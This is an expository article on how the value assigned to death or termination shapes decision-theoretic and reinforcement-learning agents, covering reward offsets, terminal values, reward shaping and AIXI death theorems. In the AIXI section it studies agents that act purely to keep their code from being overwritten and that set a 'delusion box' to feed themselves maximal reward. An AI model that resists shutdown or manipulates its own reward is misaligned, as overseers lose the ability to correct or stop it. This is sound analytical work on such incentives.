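# How the utility assigned to death or termination shapes an agent's choices

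## Utility scales, absorbing states and the value of an ending

In decision theory, a utility function gives every outcome a number, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Some outcomes are endings, such as a person dying, a firm closing, a robot breaking or someone switching off a program. The agent needs a number for these too, and that number affects how much danger it accepts, what it gives up to keep going, and sometimes whether it looks for a way to stop. Economists face the question of how to value an ending in models of bankruptcy and mortality, computer scientists when they train agents on tasks that end, and philosophers when they ask whether anyone can compare a life with no life at all. Often nobody chooses the number, and the formula or code leaves it at zero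 by default.

### Expected utility and its four axioms

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. So a risky choice can depend on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order.

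John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get those distances from preferences alone. They considered an agent that compares lotteries, a lottery being any list of outcomes with a probability for each, and they put four conditions, or axioms, on its preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
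- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a given chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, provided the remaining probability goes to the same third thing in both cases.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves this theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

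Continuity is the axiom that bears most directly on death. It implies that you would give up your present situation for a gamble between death and your present situation plus $10, as long as the chance of death were small enough. Many people say they would accept no such gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the tiny chance of being killed by a car. Some theorists still reject the axiom for death, and this dispute is part of the debate over treating death as infinitely bad.

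The theorem determines an agent's utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant to all of them produces another function that represents the same preferences. In the same way, Celsius and Fahrenheit are both valid temperature scales, though they have different zero points and degree sizes. Adding a constant cannot change a choice because the probabilities within each option sum to 1, so every option's expected utility changes by the same amount.

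Zero therefore has no meaning of its own on a utility scale. If an agent assigns 0 to death, we cannot tell whether it would avoid death until we also know what utilities it assigns to the alternatives.

### An example that seems to break the rule

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to death, 1 to living poor and 3 to living rich. It can live poor for certain or take an even gamble between living rich and dying. The gamble has an expected utility of 1.5, so the agent takes it. The table shows what happens when someone adds 10 to the agent's utilities in two different ways.

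| | Death | Living poor | Living rich | Even gamble, rich or dead | Poor for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 added to all three outcomes | 10 | 11 | 13 | 11.5 | 11 |
| 10 added to the living outcomes only | 0 | 11 | 13 | 6.5 | 11 |

Adding 10 to the utility of every outcome doesn't change the choice, as the theorem implies, but adding 10 only to the outcomes in which the agent lives reverses it by a wide margin. This second change raises each option's expected utility in proportion to its probability of survival. Certain poverty gains the full 10, while the gamble gains only 5 because it carries a 50% chance of death.

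With the original utilities, poverty sits a third of the way up from death to riches, so the agent is indifferent between certain poverty and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of riches and death otherwise. Adding the same constant to all three utilities doesn't change this. If the constant is added only to the living outcomes, poverty sits eleven thirteenths of the way up, and the agent refuses to gamble unless the chance of riches exceeds about 85%. The second addition changes the agent's preferences, which is consistent with the theorem.

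The mistake is easy to make because people tend to write utility functions over things that only the living have, such as wealth, consumption or points in a game. Death is then missing from the list of outcomes, so someone who adds a constant to "all" the utilities leaves the utility of death unchanged.

### Endings in a process that runs over time

Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied preferences to entire plays of a game. This is awkward for an agent that acts repeatedly because, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes, the whole course of events may matter, not only the final state, and the interaction may never end. Researchers usually model such an agent with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a numerical reward at each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities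 of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action.

To compare policies, the agent needs a total. The usual one is the discounted return, in which a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of reward falls as it recedes into the future. A reward now counts in full, a reward one step ahead counts γ times as much, a reward two steps ahead γ² times as much, and so on. For an agent that comes to an end at step T, the return is

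r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1) + γ^T·B

The last term contains the baseline, or terminal value, B, which is the total utility credited to the agent from the moment it dies, stops or enters a terminal state. With γ at 0.9, an agent that earns 1 at each of three steps and then ends has a return of 2.71 + 0.729B, which is 2.71 if B is 0 and −4.58 if B is −10. Discounting also applies to the ending, so an agent can reduce the loss from a bad ending by delaying it. A B of −10 lowers the return by 7.29 if the end comes at step 3, but by only about 1.2 if it comes at step 20.

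The model represents death as an absorbing state, one that the process enters and never leaves. If that state gives a reward of d at every step forever, the discounted rewards sum to B = d/(1−γ). A small reward per step can therefore produce a large baseline. For example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of −1 per step makes B equal to −100. A single penalty on entering the state has the same effect and is also included in B.

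B can reflect how the agent values what happens to others after its death, because expected utility theory does not require selfish preferences. A parent who would rather die than let a child die is ranking outcomes that include some in which the parent is dead. Such a parent has a different B for each way of dying. Most of the literature uses a single B, a simplification that suits many models.

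In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) connected the four axioms to rewards of this kind. They showed that representing an agent's preferences over histories by a discounted sum of rewards requires a fifth axiom, which governs how much a preference between two histories shrinks when the same step comes before both. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. To start the recursion, they set the utility of the empty history, which has no steps, to 0. Fixing that zero removes the freedom to add a constant, so their rewards are unique only up to a positive scale factor. Adding a constant to the reward of every step while leaving that zero in place repeats the change in the third row of the table at each step of a life.

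### Zero, the bottom of the scale, or a deliberate choice

Modellers set B in three ways. The most common is to add up the rewards until the agent stops and count nothing after that, which makes B zero by default. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) modelled death for idealised universal agents as an absorbing state with a reward of 0. They showed that, for an agent that maximises value, entering this state is equivalent to the interaction ending. Whether zero is good or bad for the agent depends entirely on the other rewards available to it.

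Sometimes the evidence does not fix those rewards well enough for the comparison to be meaningful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a learner that fits a score to a dataset of preferences. Adding a constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so the data cannot fix the constant. If someone uses the scores as rewards in tasks of varying length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable. The paper's remedy is to include the ending in the training data as a state that loops back to itself forever with a reward of 0. In its experiments, this moved the highest score in each state towards 0, though not all the way.

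A modeller can also give death the same utility as the worst outcome the agent could have had by continuing, but this need not make the agent cautious. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment where the agent chooses at each step between action 1, for a reward of 1, and action 2, for a reward of 2. Action 2 has a one-in-two chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The safe policy of always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the agent gets nothing after death, the risky policy of always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst possible continuation is a reward of 1 at every step forever. If death is given that value, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice, because dying is now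 no worse than living safely. The two policies are equally good when death is valued as a reward of 1/2 per step.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the default value of zero for death is also the bottom of the scale, because the worst possible future is an endless run of zeros. If some rewards are negative, the bottom lies below zero, and an agent that assigns death a value of zero may prefer death to continuing.

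The remaining option is to choose B deliberately, to produce a particular behaviour. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), the designer explicitly sets the value after termination too low, to compensate for rewards that would otherwise teach the wrong behaviour. Choosing B openly lets other people dispute the number. The designer must also work out how low B needs to be, which depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities involved.

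### Ceasing to exist, never existing, and dropping out of the record

B is the value of an ending for an agent that already exists, not the value of never having existed. An agent computing its return has already begun, and none of its actions lead to a world in which it never did. The two values are easy to confuse because the formula gives a return of B when T is 0, and in the scheme of Bowling and colleagues the empty history stands both for a life with no steps and for whatever remains after the last step of a long one. Someone deciding whether to create a new person does have to compare existing with never existing, but B cannot simply be carried over to that decision, because it determines an existing agent's attitude to death.

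The record of a process can also end while the process continues, or when it would have continued had anyone kept watching. Theorists run into this when an agent's beliefs include hypotheses that predict its experience up to some point and make no predictions after that. Wyeth and Hutter observe that one can interpret the probability these hypotheses leave unassigned either as ignorance about what comes next or as a chance of death, in which case the agent needs utilities for histories that stop. They know of no strong argument that this probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

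Programmers routinely face this problem when they train an agent in simulation, because time is limited and they cut most runs off after a fixed number of steps. In *Gymnasium*, a paper on a widely used library of training environments, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) distinguish termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached, from truncation, which means only that time ran out. After termination, the learning algorithm uses a value of 0 for everything that follows. After truncation, it uses an estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn. *rl-triton* (2026), a recent library of fast routines for the same calculations, makes the same distinction. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, did not separate the two clearly, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat a time limit as a real ending. For an agent that earns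 1 per step with γ at 0.99, this mistake values the future after the cut-off at 0 instead of 100.

This choice changes how the agent behaves. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that has to complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish is a termination, the agent has no reason to avoid a line through the last corner that would put it into the wall just past the finish, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, and it gives up some speed on the final lap to stay on the track.

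## Why adding a constant to every reward changes what an agent does

In the rich-or-dead gamble, adding 10 to only the living outcomes reversed the agent's choice. Now suppose a programmer thinks the rewards of an agent acting over time are too small and adds a constant c, the offset, to each one. The agent collects c only while it is alive, so the offset adds more to its total reward the longer it survives.

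### An offset is a change of baseline

Take a life that ends at step T. The offset adds c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)·c to its return, and this sum equals c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). After regrouping, the new return is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1) + γ^T·(B − c/(1−γ)) + c/(1−γ)

The last term is the same however long the agent lives, so it cannot affect a choice. The remaining terms are the return of an agent with the original rewards and a lower baseline. Adding c to the reward at every living step therefore has exactly the same effect on choices as lowering B by c/(1−γ), and subtracting c has the same effect as raising B by that amount. With γ at 0.99, adding 0.1 to each reward has the same effect as making death worse by 10.

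Subtracting B from the return of every life also leaves choices alone, and it gives a second way to see the result:

return − B = the sum over living steps of γ^t·(r_t − (1−γ)B)

If ending now is worth B, the break-even reward is (1−γ)B, the constant reward at which continuing is worth the same. Each step's reward makes continuing more or less attractive depending on whether it is above or below this level, so the agent's choices depend only on the difference between the rewards and the break-even reward. Raising every reward by c therefore has the same effect on those choices as lowering B by c/(1−γ), because both increase that difference by c.

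*Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) proves the standard result that adding (1−γ)c to every reward, including the rewards of the absorbing state, raises the value of every state by c and leaves the agent's preferences among actions unchanged. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because death gains c along with every other state. The paper's own method learns only differences in value between states, so it needs special handling where an episode ends. The value of a terminal state is fixed at 0, so the difference between a living state and a terminal one is the living state's value on an absolute scale, which the method was meant to do without.

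Without discounting, adding c to every reward raises the agent's total by c times the length of its life. No finite change in B can have the same effect, since c/(1−γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose an agent has two ways through a maze, one taking 3 steps that pay 2 each and the other taking 10 steps that pay 0.5 each. The short way earns 6 and the long way 5. Adding 1 to every reward makes them worth 9 and 15, so the agent now prefers the long way. Changing B does not affect the choice, because both routes end and the agent gets B in full either way. If every step pays the same amount, the agent's whole task is to last as long as possible when the amount is positive and to finish as soon as possible when it is negative, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) observe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

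### Safe, risky and exit

An agent with γ = 0.9 has three options. "Safe" gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. "Risky" gives a reward of 1.5 at every step, but the agent has a 10% chance of dying after each step. "Exit" ends the episode immediately and yields B.

Safe is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 whatever B is, because the agent never dies. For risky, let V be the value of being alive and following it. The agent gets 1.5 now. One step later it is either alive, with V ahead of it again, or dead, with B:

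V = 1.5 + 0.9·(0.9V + 0.1B)

Solving this gives V = 7.89 + 0.474B. Safe is best when B is below 4.44, risky when B is between 4.44 and 15, and exit when B is above 15. The second column of the table shows the offset that would produce the same choice if B stayed at 0.

| B | Equivalent offset with B = 0 | Safe | Risky | Exit | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | +1 | 10 | 3.16 | −10 | Safe |
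| 0 | 0 | 10 | 7.89 | 0 | Safe |
| 5 | −0.5 | 10 | 10.26 | 5 | Risky |
| 20 | −2 | 10 | 17.37 | 20 | Exit |

If B stays at 0 and every reward drops by 0.5, safe gives 0.5 a step and is worth 5. Risky gives 1 a step and is worth 5.26, so the agent switches to risky, which will eventually kill it. The danger is the same, and risky still gives 0.5 a step more than safe. But a safe life is now worth half as much, so the agent loses less by dying.

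The rule of thumb that positive rewards make an agent want to keep going and negative rewards make it want to stop is right about exit, which becomes best only when the offset pushes even the reward of 1.5 below zero. The sign of the rewards also matters for this choice in the theorems on AIXI, an idealised universal agent, and in the habits of trained learners. But the rule doesn't predict the switch from safe to risky, which happens while every reward is still positive. With B at 0, subtracting more than 0.444 from each reward is enough to cause it.

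### The general pattern

The example has three options, but the same thing happens with any number of them. For any policy, let R be the expected discounted reward that the agent earns while alive, and let D be the expected value of γ^T, counting γ^T as 0 if death never comes. D is the expected discount at death. It runs from 0, for a policy under which the agent never dies, to 1, for one that ends at once. The policy is worth

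R + D·B

On a graph with B on the horizontal axis, each policy is a straight line with slope D. The slope is 0 for safe, 0.474 for risky, and 1 for exit.

An agent that chooses the best policy at each B is always on the highest line, so its optimal value is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. This edge is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as B rises. The slope at any point is the D of the policy the agent has chosen there. If the process has finitely many states and actions, then at each B some policy that fixes one action for each state is optimal. There are finitely many such policies, so the edge has finitely many corners. These corners are the thresholds, 4.44 and 15 in the example. Between thresholds, changing B may change the value of the agent's situation without changing what the agent does.

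The claim that a higher B never postpones the end has a short proof. Suppose policy 1 is best at baseline B₁, and policy 2 is best at a higher baseline B₂. Then

R₁ + D₁B₁ ≥ R₂ + D₂B₁

R₂ + D₂B₂ ≥ R₁ + D₁B₂

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (D₂ − D₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≥ 0. Since B₂ > B₁, D₂ must be at least as large as D₁. The equivalence with offsets also implies that adding a positive constant to the living rewards never makes the chosen policy end sooner.

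"Sooner" and "later" refer here to D, not to average lifespan. Suppose an agent is certain to die at step 10 under one policy, and is equally likely to die at step 1 or step 100 under another. With γ at 0.9, D is 0.35 for the first policy and 0.45 for the second, because discounting gives the early death far more weight than the late one. A rise in B can therefore move the agent from the first policy to the second, which raises its average lifespan from 10 steps to about 50.

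If no action affects when the end comes, every policy has the same D. The lines are then parallel, and neither B nor any offset affects the choice. This happens in a game with a fixed number of rounds. It also happens in the example if we remove exit and give safe the same 10% risk as risky. Safe is then worth 5.26 + 0.474B and risky 7.89 + 0.474B, so risky is better by 2.63 at every B. If we restore exit, B matters again because the agent can choose when to end. B also cancels only if it is the same for all endings. An agent that values different deaths differently will care which one it gets, even if it can't affect when it dies.

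### Discounting as a chance of death

The discount factor can be read as a survival probability. An agent that doesn't discount but survives each step with probability γ is alive to collect the reward at step t with probability γ^t. Its expected total is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted return. A γ of 0.9 then means a 10% chance of death per step and an average life of ten steps. With B at 0, the risky option can be valued the same way. Its own 10% risk of death comes on top of the background 10%, so the agent survives each step with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its expected total is 1.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 7.89.

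Treating discounting as a risk of background death works only if that death is worth zero. Suppose B, the utility assigned to termination, is 5. The formula then gives the agent 5 if the risky option kills it but nothing if background death happens first, and this difference needs a justification. Suppose instead that both deaths are worth 5. Every policy then eventually ends in a death worth 5, and the timing doesn't matter because the agent isn't impatient. Safe is worth 15, risky 12.89 and exit 5, and the ranking would be the same for any other B. This is because a background death worth 5 adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the expected reward of each living step, and adding 0.5 to every reward exactly cancels the effect of a B of 5 on the ranking.

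So someone who defends discounting as a way to represent the risk of death, and who also thinks all deaths are equally bad, should not expect the badness of death to affect choices in this model. I suspect few people who defend discounting this way have that consequence in mind.

This reading of γ also fails when the danger changes with age, place or behaviour, because a single γ describes a constant risk. If an agent's own actions change the risk, the model has to include death as an event and assign it a value. Some discounting also reflects impatience. An impatient agent gains by delaying a bad death, so for that agent the value of background death only partly cancels.

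### Terminal value as a setting to tune

A designer can also use B to correct an agent's behaviour. Engineers often want an agent to maximise the plain sum of its rewards, but train it on the discounted sum because learning is more stable. The best policy for one sum can be the worst for the other. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) use B to correct for this mismatch in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*.

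Their example has three states, the third of them terminal. In the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second, and either action gives a reward of −1. In the second state, it can return to the first for a reward of γ or move to the terminal state for a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9 and B = 0, the undiscounted rewards for a round trip between the first two states add up to −0.1. An agent that circles forever therefore gets an undiscounted total of minus infinity, while one that goes straight from the first state to the terminal state gets −2. With discounting, an agent in the second state gets 0.9 for going back and then −1 a step later, which is discounted to −0.9. The round trip totals 0 and leaving gives −1, so the agent circles forever. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't change this, because the reward for going back rises with it.

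Yin and colleagues fix this by setting the terminal value to 2/γ, which is 2.22 here. Leaving from the second state is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 2.22 = 1, while circling is worth 0, so the agent leaves. Any terminal value above 1/γ, or 1.11, where the lines for the two policies cross, would have been enough.

They also prove a theorem for tasks with no randomness in which every living step pays the same reward r. The return of a life of length T is then

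r/(1−γ) + γ^T·(B − r/(1−γ))

so everything depends on which side of r/(1−γ) the baseline falls. If B is below it, longer lives have higher discounted returns. If B is above it, shorter ones do. When r is positive, the plain sum favours long lives, so the two objectives rank all policies identically if B is below r/(1−γ), and in exactly opposite orders if B is above it. When r is negative, it is the other way round: they agree if B is above r/(1−γ) and disagree if it is below. (The printed theorem has the objectives agreeing in that last case too, which must be a slip, because the formula rules it out.)

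In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent gets 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced. In MountainCar, another standard problem, it loses 1 for each step until it drives a car out of a valley. With γ at 0.99, the thresholds are 100 and −100. The default baseline of zero is below the first, so the agent prefers to keep the pole balanced, and above the second, so it prefers to get the car out and end the episode. Both preferences are correct for the task.

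The theorems are weaker when rewards vary. If all rewards are positive and the agent can avoid ending, Yin and colleagues give a terminal value low enough to guarantee that it does. For a task with ten states, no randomness, rewards between 1 and 2 and γ at 0.9, their formula requires B to be below about −25.8, though any B below about −5.8 is enough. An agent with a fixed action for each state must end within nine steps if it ends at all, and with B below −5.8, even the best run that ends is worth less than an endless one earning 1 a step. If all rewards are negative, their theorem guarantees only that the agent won't follow the worst possible policy.

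They recommend tuning the terminal value, like γ. They point out that for any two finite histories of different lengths, some terminal value reverses the order of their discounted returns. The advice is sound, but the same B applies to every history, so a value that corrects one comparison may make another wrong. For larger tasks they switch to a different method, which spreads the correction over the rewards of each recorded run.

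### Reward shaping and the term left over at the end

An offset adds the same amount to every step the agent is alive. Designers also add rewards that vary from state to state, as hints to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. These hints can produce unwanted behaviour even when B plays no part. Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

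Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This pays the agent for moving to a higher potential and charges it for coming back down. Over a whole life the intermediate potentials cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. For a life that ends at step T in state s_T, the hints add up to

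γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on where the agent starts, so it cannot affect a choice. If the agent's life never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The hints then leave the best policies unchanged, and the cyclist gains nothing by going in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other extra reward for moves between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment.

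If life does end, the first term remains, and it has the same form as γ^T·B. A potential of Φ at a final state raises the baseline of that ending by Φ. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can finish in either of two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. The designer has given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With the shaping rewards included, the first state is worth 1000γ and the second is worth 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore picks the lower-reward state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and practically every discount factor in use is above that.

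Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed removing the shaping reward from the final move instead, but that leaves the same problem with the potential of the state just before the end. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the leftover term can change the agent's behavior, while the starting term can't, because the agent's actions influence where it finishes but not where it began.

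Grześ also applies the rule to episodes that stop on a time limit, which is right if the learning algorithm counts no reward after the cut-off. The rule is wrong if the algorithm treats the cut-off as a truncation and adds an estimate of future reward. That estimate already includes the remaining hints, which are together worth −Φ(s_T), so it cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential to zero as well would introduce the bias that the rule is meant to prevent.

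Müller and Kudenko note that adding c to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the potential c/(γ−1). If the terminal state has this potential too, the leftover term is −γ^T·c/(1−γ), the drop in baseline derived at the start. Their version gives the terminal state a potential of zero, so the amount added to the agent's final reward is c/(1−γ) instead of c. In the example with safe, risky and exit, this version subtracts 5 from the reward when the agent dies or exits and 0.5 from every other reward. The three options are then worth 5, 2.89 and −5, each 5 less than before, so the agent still chooses safe.

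In theory, adding a constant to the potentials of all non-terminal states doesn't change which policies are best, but Müller and Kudenko found that it measurably improved learning in practice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, uses this case to show the limits of such guarantees, which don't determine how quickly a learner finds the best policies. The constant can also hinder learning. It adds a large bonus or penalty to every final move, and Müller and Kudenko warn that a learner may spend its early exploration rushing towards any ending, or avoiding all of them, including the goal.

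Some recent systems learn the potentials during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes one that keeps revising them. The paper's only requirement for tasks that end is that terminal states have zero potential. Bahrpeyma adds that a learned potential won't necessarily meet this requirement by itself, so the programmer has to impose it.

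## Death as zero reward in the universal agent AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally rational learner, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a definition of general intelligence. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler environments start with more weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the whole mixture. No computer could run AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that it is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets more reward on average over all these environments,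 weighted by the prior, although another agent may get more in a particular one.

AIXI acts on its environment from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. AIXI's definition includes no body or machine that could break. Its probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall represents death.

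### Why some of the probability goes missing

A universal predictor would be a rule that learns to predict every computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable rule can do this. For any computable rule that predicts sequences of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the rule at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the rule is, but the rule never learns to predict it.

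Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, who founded the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, settled for a weaker requirement. A computer can approximate the probabilities of their universal predictor from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true values, though nobody can tell how close they are. To do this, the computer has to work through a list of all the hypotheses. It can easily list every program, but it can't list only those that go on producing output forever, because that would require solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The list therefore includes programs that print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another.

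Suppose an agent has two hypotheses with equal weight. One program prints 1 forever, and the other prints 1 three times and then nothing. After three 1s, the agent gives another 1 a probability of one half and every other percept a probability of zero, so half of the probability is left over. A distribution with this kind of gap is called a semimeasure. Formally, the probability of a history is at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-step extensions, whereas in an ordinary probability measure the two are equal.

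Some theorists avoid the gap by assuming it doesn't arise. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe a universal agent that predicts its own future reward without modelling the environment. They require every environment's probabilities to sum to 1, and the interaction never stops, so a modeller who wanted to include death would have to add it as a state and choose its reward.

### Two definitions of death

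*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. After a history h and an action a, the semimeasure loss of an environment ν is

L(h, a) = 1 − the sum of ν(e | h, a) over all percepts e

and this is the probability that no percept arrives. The agent is a function that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action, so without a new percept it can never act again. The definition is very general. For any sequence of death risks, varying with the agent's history in any way, some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

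The paper's other definition treats death as an absorbing state, in which the environment returns the same "death percept", with a fixed reward, at every step. The two definitions are equivalent for a value-maximising agent if that reward is 0 (Theorem 5).

The proof constructs a second environment from the first. The new environment gives every ordinary percept the same probability as before and assigns the missing probability to the death percept, so the probabilities sum to 1. Once the death percept appears, it is permanent. The value of a policy is a sum over all future steps and percept sequences, in which each term is a discounted reward multiplied by its probability. Terms without the death percept are the same in both environments, and terms for steps after death add nothing because their reward is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and the agent makes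 the same choices.

An agent that uses semimeasures has a baseline B of zero, even though nobody chose that value. The paper adds that such an agent can plan around its own death without explicitly representing it.

### From avoiding death to seeking it

The next two theorems concern AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows the true environment. They assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

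An action that leads to certain and immediate death is worth exactly 0. If no reward is negative and some available action has a positive value, AIμ never takes the fatal action (Theorem 7). If every reward is negative, any action that might keep the agent alive for another step has a negative value, so AIμ takes the fatal action whenever there is one (Theorem 8). Moving the range of rewards from [0,1] to [−1,0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The proof of Theorem 8 requires rewards strictly below 0, because an agent that could collect 0 at every step forever would be indifferent between doing so and dying.

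Theorem 7 covers only cases where death is certain, and an agent with non-negative rewards may still accept a high risk of dying. Suppose successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent can take 0.1 per step safely, or 1 per step with a 50% chance of dying before each reward. The safe policy is worth 0.1 and the dangerous one 1/3, so the agent chooses the dangerous one and collects an average of one reward before it dies.

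The reversal is consistent with the rule that adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *On the Computability of AIXI* that shifting the rewards leaves the best policies unchanged if the environment is a proper probability measure. That condition is not met here. In a semimeasure, the shift changes only the rewards the agent receives while alive, so it is an offset with the same effect as raising B. Subtracting 1 from the reward of the death percept in the second environment as well restores the agent's original choices.

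The earlier paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) showed how strongly a fixed zero for death can favour survival. Its agent, modelled on AIXI, has a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its own inputs, including its reward. The environment can also overwrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the replacement is a program that always takes the same action and receives a reward of 0. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the agent does best by setting the box to give a reward of 1 and leaving it there. Its total reward is then the number of steps for which its code remains intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

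That result depends on the box giving a reward of 1 and replacement giving 0. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 and replacement still gave 0, the box could give no more reward than being overwritten, and the agent would have no reason to protect its code. Ring and Orseau found another exception: an agent that values knowledge of its environment has no use for the box, because it learns nothing from fake inputs. It still tries to stay intact so that it can learn more.

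### What an agent learns by surviving

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to use experience to estimate its risk of death. This estimate goes to zero in a safe environment (Theorem 9), but also in a dangerous one.

This can be seen by comparing the true, dangerous environment with a "normalised" copy, in which the missing probability is shared out among the percepts in proportion to their existing probabilities, so that the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it, the copy has assigned a higher probability to what happened than the true environment did. Theorem 10 proves that the weight of the true environment relative to its safe copy can never rise.

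Suppose an agent is 99% sure that every step carries a 10% risk of death, and gives the remaining 1% to an otherwise identical hypothesis with no danger. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After 50 steps the odds have fallen from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 2, and the agent puts the risk of the next step at 3.4%. After 100 steps it puts the risk at about 0.03%, although the risk is still 10% if the dangerous hypothesis is true.

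Under the dangerous hypothesis, surviving 50 such steps has a probability of about 1 in 200, so any Bayesian should take survival as evidence of safety. But the agent can only gather evidence of safety, because the one event that would favour the dangerous hypothesis is its own death, after which it learns nothing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls this an observation selection effect. As the agent grows more confident that it is safe, its behaviour moves away from that of AIμ, which knows the real risk.

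By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death tends to zero in the limit, and the proof relies on AIXI's particular prior. In practice, this limit matters less than the overconfidence that builds up before it, because an agent facing a constant 10% risk per step has zero probability of living forever. Theorem 10 derives this overconfidence for any Bayesian agent that has the safe copy among its hypotheses.

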